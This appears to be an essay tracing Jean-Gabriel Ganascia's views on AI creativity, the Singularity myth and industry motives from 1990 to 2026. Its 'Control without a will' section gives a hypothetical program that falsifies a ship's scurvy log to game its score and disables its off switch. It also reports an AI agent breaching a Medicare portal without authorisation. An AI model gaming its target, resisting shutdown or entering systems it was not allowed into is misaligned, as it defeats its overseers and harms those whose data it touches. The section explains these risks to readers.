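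Whether machines have become intelligent depends more on performance. Sébastien Konieczny, an AI researcher at Lens, told CNRS Le Journal that the goal is for machines to outperform people at tasks considered intelligent because only people could do them. By this standard, machines are intelligent in far more ways than they were in 2017. The same article describes conversation with programs of that period as "(almost) sensible", a description that no longer fits current models.

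The publisher's claim that programs understand texts was overstated in 2017 but is now mostly true, if understanding a text means answering questions about it, summarising it and noticing where it contradicts itself. If understanding also requires awareness of what the text is about, better answers do not settle whether programs understand. A functionalist would count those answers as evidence, but Ganascia's distinction between simulating intelligence and possessing it was not a prediction about what programs would fail to do. Their progress since 1990 therefore neither strengthens nor weakens his position on consciousness.

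### Can machines create?

Ganascia had also worked on creativity, which is not in the publisher's summary. By 2005 his research team had produced applications in musical composition and scientific discovery, and was focusing increasingly on creativity. He described one project, on jazz improvisation, to La Réserve Magazine. The researchers began with a model, identified the musical elements that belonged to a given context, and combined them according to certain laws. Musicians who commented on the results found them interesting.

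From this experience he concluded that machines can simulate parts of the creative process and so help people understand it, but that they "are not going to start imagining things or writing great novels". He thought the idea of creation had something magical about it, a sensitivity and soulfulness beyond physics.

Mathematics is now a hard test of the first half of that prediction. By late 2026, AI systems had solved problems that had been open for decades.

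A program that looks for proofs needs some way to identify promising steps, although a sceptic might say that it simply tries more possibilities than a person can. If each step of a proof offers ten choices, there are a hundred billion billion ways to write 20 steps. A program that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to go through them all.

If imagining includes coming up with an argument nobody had thought of, Ganascia's prediction has failed. He could reply that the models recombine what they learned from human mathematicians, much as his jazz program recombined musical elements. But human mathematicians also build on what they have read, and since most combinations of known ideas lead nowhere, finding one that works is a large part of what people mean by mathematical creativity.

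He could also appeal to sensitivity and soulfulness. Proofs are no evidence that a machine has either, so they don't refute this part of his view. But this part doesn't predict what machines will produce, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether a machine can be creative.

The results also make it harder to defend his remark that machines owe their intelligence to the people who endow them with it. The remark was plainly true of CHARADE. People also built the new models and wrote much of what the models learned from, but nobody gave them the solutions to the open problems, because nobody had found any yet.

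The second half of his prediction, about "great novels", is harder to test. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, and developers can use such checks to train a model. Readers have no comparable way to check whether a novel is great, and they may take decades to agree that it is.

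## From received ideas to the critique of the Singularity, 2017 to 2026

Seuil published Ganascia's *Le mythe de la Singularité* in February 2017, in the same series as *L'âme-machine*. Le Cavalier Bleu published his volume on received ideas, *Vers une domination programmée ?*, in print that April and as an e-book on 8 August. The volume on received ideas is therefore a companion to the Singularity book rather than a step towards it, and only his earlier introductions came first.

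### The answer to the title

In French, "programmée" can mean "written into a program" or "scheduled in advance", so the title of Ganascia's Cavalier Bleu book raises the question of whether machines are bound to rule us. In its summary, the publisher answers no, counting our future slavery among the received ideas and promising that the book will explain what AI will never be "except in the cinema".

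The summary contains no argument, but Ganascia gave one to La Réserve Magazine. He said that nothing about machines is predetermined, and that people will always have the power to decide what kind of society they want. He saw the story of machines suddenly seizing power as an old myth in which the creature turns on its creator.

He had rejected this belief by the time of the 2005 lecture, where he dismissed Hugo de Garis's hordes of artificial beings. The appeal to human freedom is not in the lecture or the known passages of *L'âme-machine*. It may have been in the 2007 book, whose chapters are unknown, as may any of the arguments described below as new.

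### A prophecy with a date

Ganascia's *Le mythe de la singularité* adds a comparison with religion. In its summary of the book, the publisher speaks of a "new millenarianism". Millenarians believe that the present world will soon end and a perfect age will follow for the faithful. The summary names, among others, Ray Kurzweil of Google and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who announce the Singularity, and Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, who worried about it. Some believers in the Singularity also hope to become immortal by copying their minds onto computers.

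In *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution*, a review of the book on Le blog de Ben Ari, the neurobiologist Yehezkel Ben-Ari found the likeness to monotheistic religions striking and compared Kurzweil's future to a Garden of Eden populated by immortal man-machines. *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (Leroux and Larivée, 2025), which draws heavily on Ganascia's book, contains an even closer parallel. It describes the American writer Vernor Vinge's prediction that only those who adopt the technology will survive the Singularity while everyone else is left behind, much as religious prophets divide humanity into the saved and the damned.

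The comparison appears to be new in 2017, although Ganascia had complained in 2005 that the public treated the year 2000 bug as an apocalypse. The comparison helps explain why the Singularity appeals to people, but a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be right. Astronomers, for example, predict the end of life on Earth, and we judge that prediction by their calculations.

Leroux and Larivée add that the Singularity is unscientific because no fact could refute it. Yet they also report that Vinge expected it to occur in 2023, a prediction that could be refuted and turned out to be wrong. Predictions of later dates can't be judged yet.

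### Does exponential growth lead to a Singularity?

Supporters of the Singularity often appeal to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the number grows by a factor of 1,024 in twenty years. If each doubling took three years, it would grow by a factor of only about 100. A modest slowdown therefore changes a forecast greatly, and engineers cannot shrink transistors forever.

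Kurzweil traces the acceleration from the origin of life through the first mammals, agriculture and cities to the personal computer. Ben-Ari objects that he ignores the mass extinctions, five of which occurred between 445 and 66 million years ago. The extinctions show that the process was uneven, but the last one cleared the way for mammals, which are on Kurzweil's list. The choice of milestones is a more serious weakness. People know recent history in more detail, so the gaps in any such list will tend to get shorter towards the present.

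Leroux and Larivée also think supporters of the Singularity contradict themselves by assuming that Moore's law will continue without a break and then using it to predict a break in history. But steady change can have a sudden effect, as when water warming by one degree a minute reaches 100 degrees and boils. Supporters still have to explain what the threshold is for machines and why crossing it would matter.

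The mathematics supports a narrower version of the complaint. Let *y* stand for a machine's capability. If it grows at the rate *ky*, the growth is exponential. Capability then multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, and no date stands out. If it grows at the rate *ky*², the solution is

*y* = 1 / (*k*(*T* − *t*))

which becomes infinite at the date *T*. With *k* = 1 and time in years, *y* is 0.1 ten years before *T*, 1 a year before, and 10 about five weeks before. Only this second kind of growth has a singularity in the mathematician's sense. To get it, each improvement must speed up the next one more than in proportion.

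The argument for the Singularity therefore depends on self-improvement. Leroux and Larivée cite Ganascia's book for a version in which an AI creates other, increasingly powerful AIs. Doubts about Moore's law do not rule out this scenario, since researchers or programs can also find better methods for existing chips. Neither the 2005 lecture nor the known passages of the 1990 book discuss exponential trends, so this part of the critique also seems to be new.

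Leroux and Larivée also take from the book the claim that a machine generates no knowledge and only processes what people already know. The mathematical results of 2026 refute this claim, which extends Ganascia's older view that machines owe their intelligence to us. Ganascia's own position may have been less sweeping, since he told La Réserve Magazine that AI uses masses of information "to build new knowledge".

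### The firefighter who starts fires

Ganascia's best-known charge is about the motives of industry leaders who sound the alarm about AI. He compares them to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires. Leroux and Larivée borrow the image and point out that some of those who warn about AI also invest enormous sums in it. They report two of his explanations, an addiction to grandiose projects and the publicity that companies gain.

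Alexandre and Comte (2021), in *L'IA, entre fascination et rejet*, take another explanation from Ganascia's work, that a staged debate about AI that might rule the world distracts from the economic interests of the large digital companies and from what their programs already do. Their own example is the self-driving car. In the late 2010s people argued about whether such a car should save its passengers or a child who had run into the road, and gave less thought to whether they wanted self-driving cars at all.

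The charge grew out of one Ganascia made in 2005, when he accused de Garis and Bill Joy of seeking sensation. In 2017 he turned from the vanity of individuals to the interests of companies. He also had an example of how grand promises can affect public spending. Leroux and Larivée cite him on the Human Brain Project, a plan to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer, which the European Union funded with about a billion dollars. More than a hundred researchers objected to its management, aims and cost. Ganascia had been sceptical about copying the brain since 1990.

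A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from fear, so evidence of a motive is only a reason to check the warning. Some people who give warnings also lack this motive. Hawking, for example, was a physicist with no AI company to promote. In December 2026 Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne Université, where Ganascia also teaches, warned of "major risks" without safeguards, as Jourdin (2026) reports in *Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs*.

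The charge is still made in France. In *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), an article in the trade-union magazine NVO, Clément Pouré argues that the belief that AI threatens human existence helps technology giants steer public debate and influence regulation. He adds that research has tirelessly refuted this belief. This is an overstatement, because some leading researchers share the concern.

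### The French debate of 2017

Members of parliament were also trying to calm the public. Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator, submitted their report, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence"), on 15 March 2017, after the Singularity book and shortly before the Cavalier Bleu volume. De Ganay and Gillot (2017) traced the alarm to an open letter of January 2015 with 700 signatories, and wrote that no serious argument supported its warning. This was unfair, since the organisers had published the letter with a research agenda that discussed how to verify and control AI systems.

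The two politicians were more careful about the Singularity. In one heading they accept that it may pose a long-term risk, and in the next they call it a dystopian prophecy that nobody can demonstrate scientifically, though nobody could demonstrate the opposite either.

Four of de Ganay and Gillot's 15 proposals aimed to demystify AI. They wanted computing lessons from primary school, public campaigns with television programmes and an international AI fair, training in the practical consequences of AI, and vigilance against alarmist uses of the term. Ganascia's books served the same purpose. But the first of the 15 proposals was to avoid heavy legal constraints on AI research. Anyone who shares Ganascia's suspicion of the companies has a reason to want firm rules for them.

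Laurent Alexandre, a French surgeon and entrepreneur, took a more dramatic view. On Belgian radio that October, he called for the economy, education and the social system to be reorganised in preparation for AI. Delvenne and Macq (2017) complained in the Belgian magazine *Le Vif* that technophile "experts" like him nearly monopolised the debate. They also quoted the demand that Europeans fight Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple to avoid becoming a "digital colony". Ganascia told Le Quotidien du Médecin that Alexandre exaggerated but had "excellent intuitions" about how such companies were replacing states.

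### Control without a will

A machine's lack of will or consciousness does not guarantee that we can keep it under control. In 1859 a settler released rabbits in Australia so that he could hunt them. The rabbits had no intention of taking over the continent, but people have never managed to get rid of them.

Bostrom makes the point about machines with a thought experiment in which someone tells a very capable AI to make paperclips, and it turns the whole planet into paperclip factories because nothing in its goal protects people. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) includes this case among five scenarios for human extinction. Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) draw on Bostrom and on the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. They also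 rely on exponential growth in machines' abilities, but the worry about control does not depend on such growth, because a machine only has to be good enough at pursuing the wrong goal.

Suppose a shipping company tells a program to minimize the number of scurvy cases recorded in the ship's log. The program scores each plan out of 100 and picks the plan with the highest score. Buying fruit prevents most cases and scores 95. Deleting the doctor's entries scores 100, so the program deletes them.

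The company therefore adds an off switch. The crew now has a 20% chance of noticing the deletions and turning the program off, which would reduce its score to 0. The expected score for deleting entries falls to 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the program buys fruit instead. But if the program can disable the switch first, losing one point, deleting entries scores 99 and is again the best option.

The program only compares numbers, and it neither fears being switched off nor dislikes the crew. The company can forbid it to touch the switch, but then the company also has to foresee every other way the program could get around the crew.

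Ganascia has worked on a related problem. SCAI's profile *GANASCIA Jean-Gabriel* lists a 2015 chapter of his on resolving ethical conflicts with non-monotonic reasoning, a form of reasoning in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For instance, a program steering a ship might conclude that it should stay on course, then withdraw that conclusion when a sailor falls overboard. Such methods let people write rules with exceptions, but people still have to think of the exceptions.

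Stellar Moments' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the deep-learning pioneer explained to the French journalist HugoDécrypte why people cannot count on unplugging a dangerous AI. In France, Andler and Khamassi give another reason in *IA, quo vadis ?* to treat control and consciousness as separate questions. AI researchers set consciousness, understanding and emotion aside early on. Autonomy, which Andler and Khamassi define as the ability to set one's own goals and arrange actions to reach them, is now becoming a practical question again because AI and robotics are coming together. Engineers can therefore make systems more autonomous without first making them conscious.

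The scurvy program is invented, and it has an accurate picture of its situation and access to its own switch. Evidence about real systems is more mixed. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, mentions hacking by OpenAI agents among the year's events. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June one such agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, and the agent did not take over anything. But it entered a system it had no right to enter, and whether it was conscious made no difference to the people whose data the portal held.

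### Ganascia's reply: look at the owners

Ganascia sees the danger as political. He told La Réserve Magazine that democratic states are tied to a territory and follow strict rules, while the digital world gives unlimited space and power to unaccountable forces. In the interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, he said that the large digital companies want to take over internal security, finance, justice and defence from the state, and that he had warned of this risk in the Singularity book. He also said that these companies do not form a coalition, because they are all rivals.

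The Australian case also supports him. The government learned of the breach only in September, three months later, and that delay illustrates the kind of unaccountable power he describes.

But his reply adds a second danger without removing the first. The rivalry he describes could make systems harder to control, since a company that stops to test its product may lose customers to one that does not. Ganascia says that freedom makes us responsible for what we do with machines. The shipping company is responsible for the target it set, but that doesn't restore the deleted entries or repair the switch.

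Michael I. Jordan, an American pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris, holds a similar view. He told Cerf that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term, and he studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon. He blames much of the alarm on naive young employees in Silicon Valley who have never built products for real customers. Like the charge against the companies, this explains why people give warnings without addressing whether the warnings are right.

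Ganascia has a better case on priorities. The Numerama article suggests that the most credible danger may be AI's effect on society, through unemployment, disinformation and division. Someone who accepts the paperclip argument can still agree that these problems are more certain and need attention now.

### After ChatGPT

The Singularity book won the Roberval prize and appeared in Japanese, Portuguese, Korean and Arabic. Ganascia returned to general readers in September 2024 with *L'IA expliquée aux humains* ("AI Explained to Humans"), a dialogue with four imaginary schoolchildren. *A.I. explained to humans* (2025), an announcement of a talk by Ganascia from the research foundation FMSH, describes the book's contents. The book covers deep learning and ChatGPT, and discusses whether machines will surpass us, become conscious or eliminate jobs. It also discusses how to anticipate the "major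 risks" they pose. This sounds more worried than the 2017 summaries, but the announcement does not specify the risks.

An extract by Ganascia on art, which Labourdette (2024) reprints in *Selected excerpts on Artificial Intelligence*, is much closer to his earlier views. Ganascia writes that a machine needs someone to give it the characters, the context and the style, and that the artist always makes the gesture that begins a work. He concludes that machines "don't overtake us" but help us, if we have talent, to go beyond our own abilities.

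This slightly revises his earlier prediction about great novels. In 2024 he accepts that machines take part in writing, and bases the human role on initiative and choice. This claim is easier to defend but weaker, since a patron who commissions a painting and chooses its subject also takes the initiative, yet we call the painter the artist.

In the talk at the Maison Suger in Paris on 5 March 2025, Ganascia discussed generated images using the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between signs that resemble their object and signs physically connected to it, as smoke is to fire. A photograph of a minister taking a bribe is evidence because light from the scene produced it. A generated image can look the same when there was no bribe. Ganascia warned that the political consequences could be disastrous. In 2005 he had feared that people would confuse the real with the imaginary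 out of ignorance, but even a well-informed viewer may be unable to tell a generated image from a photograph.
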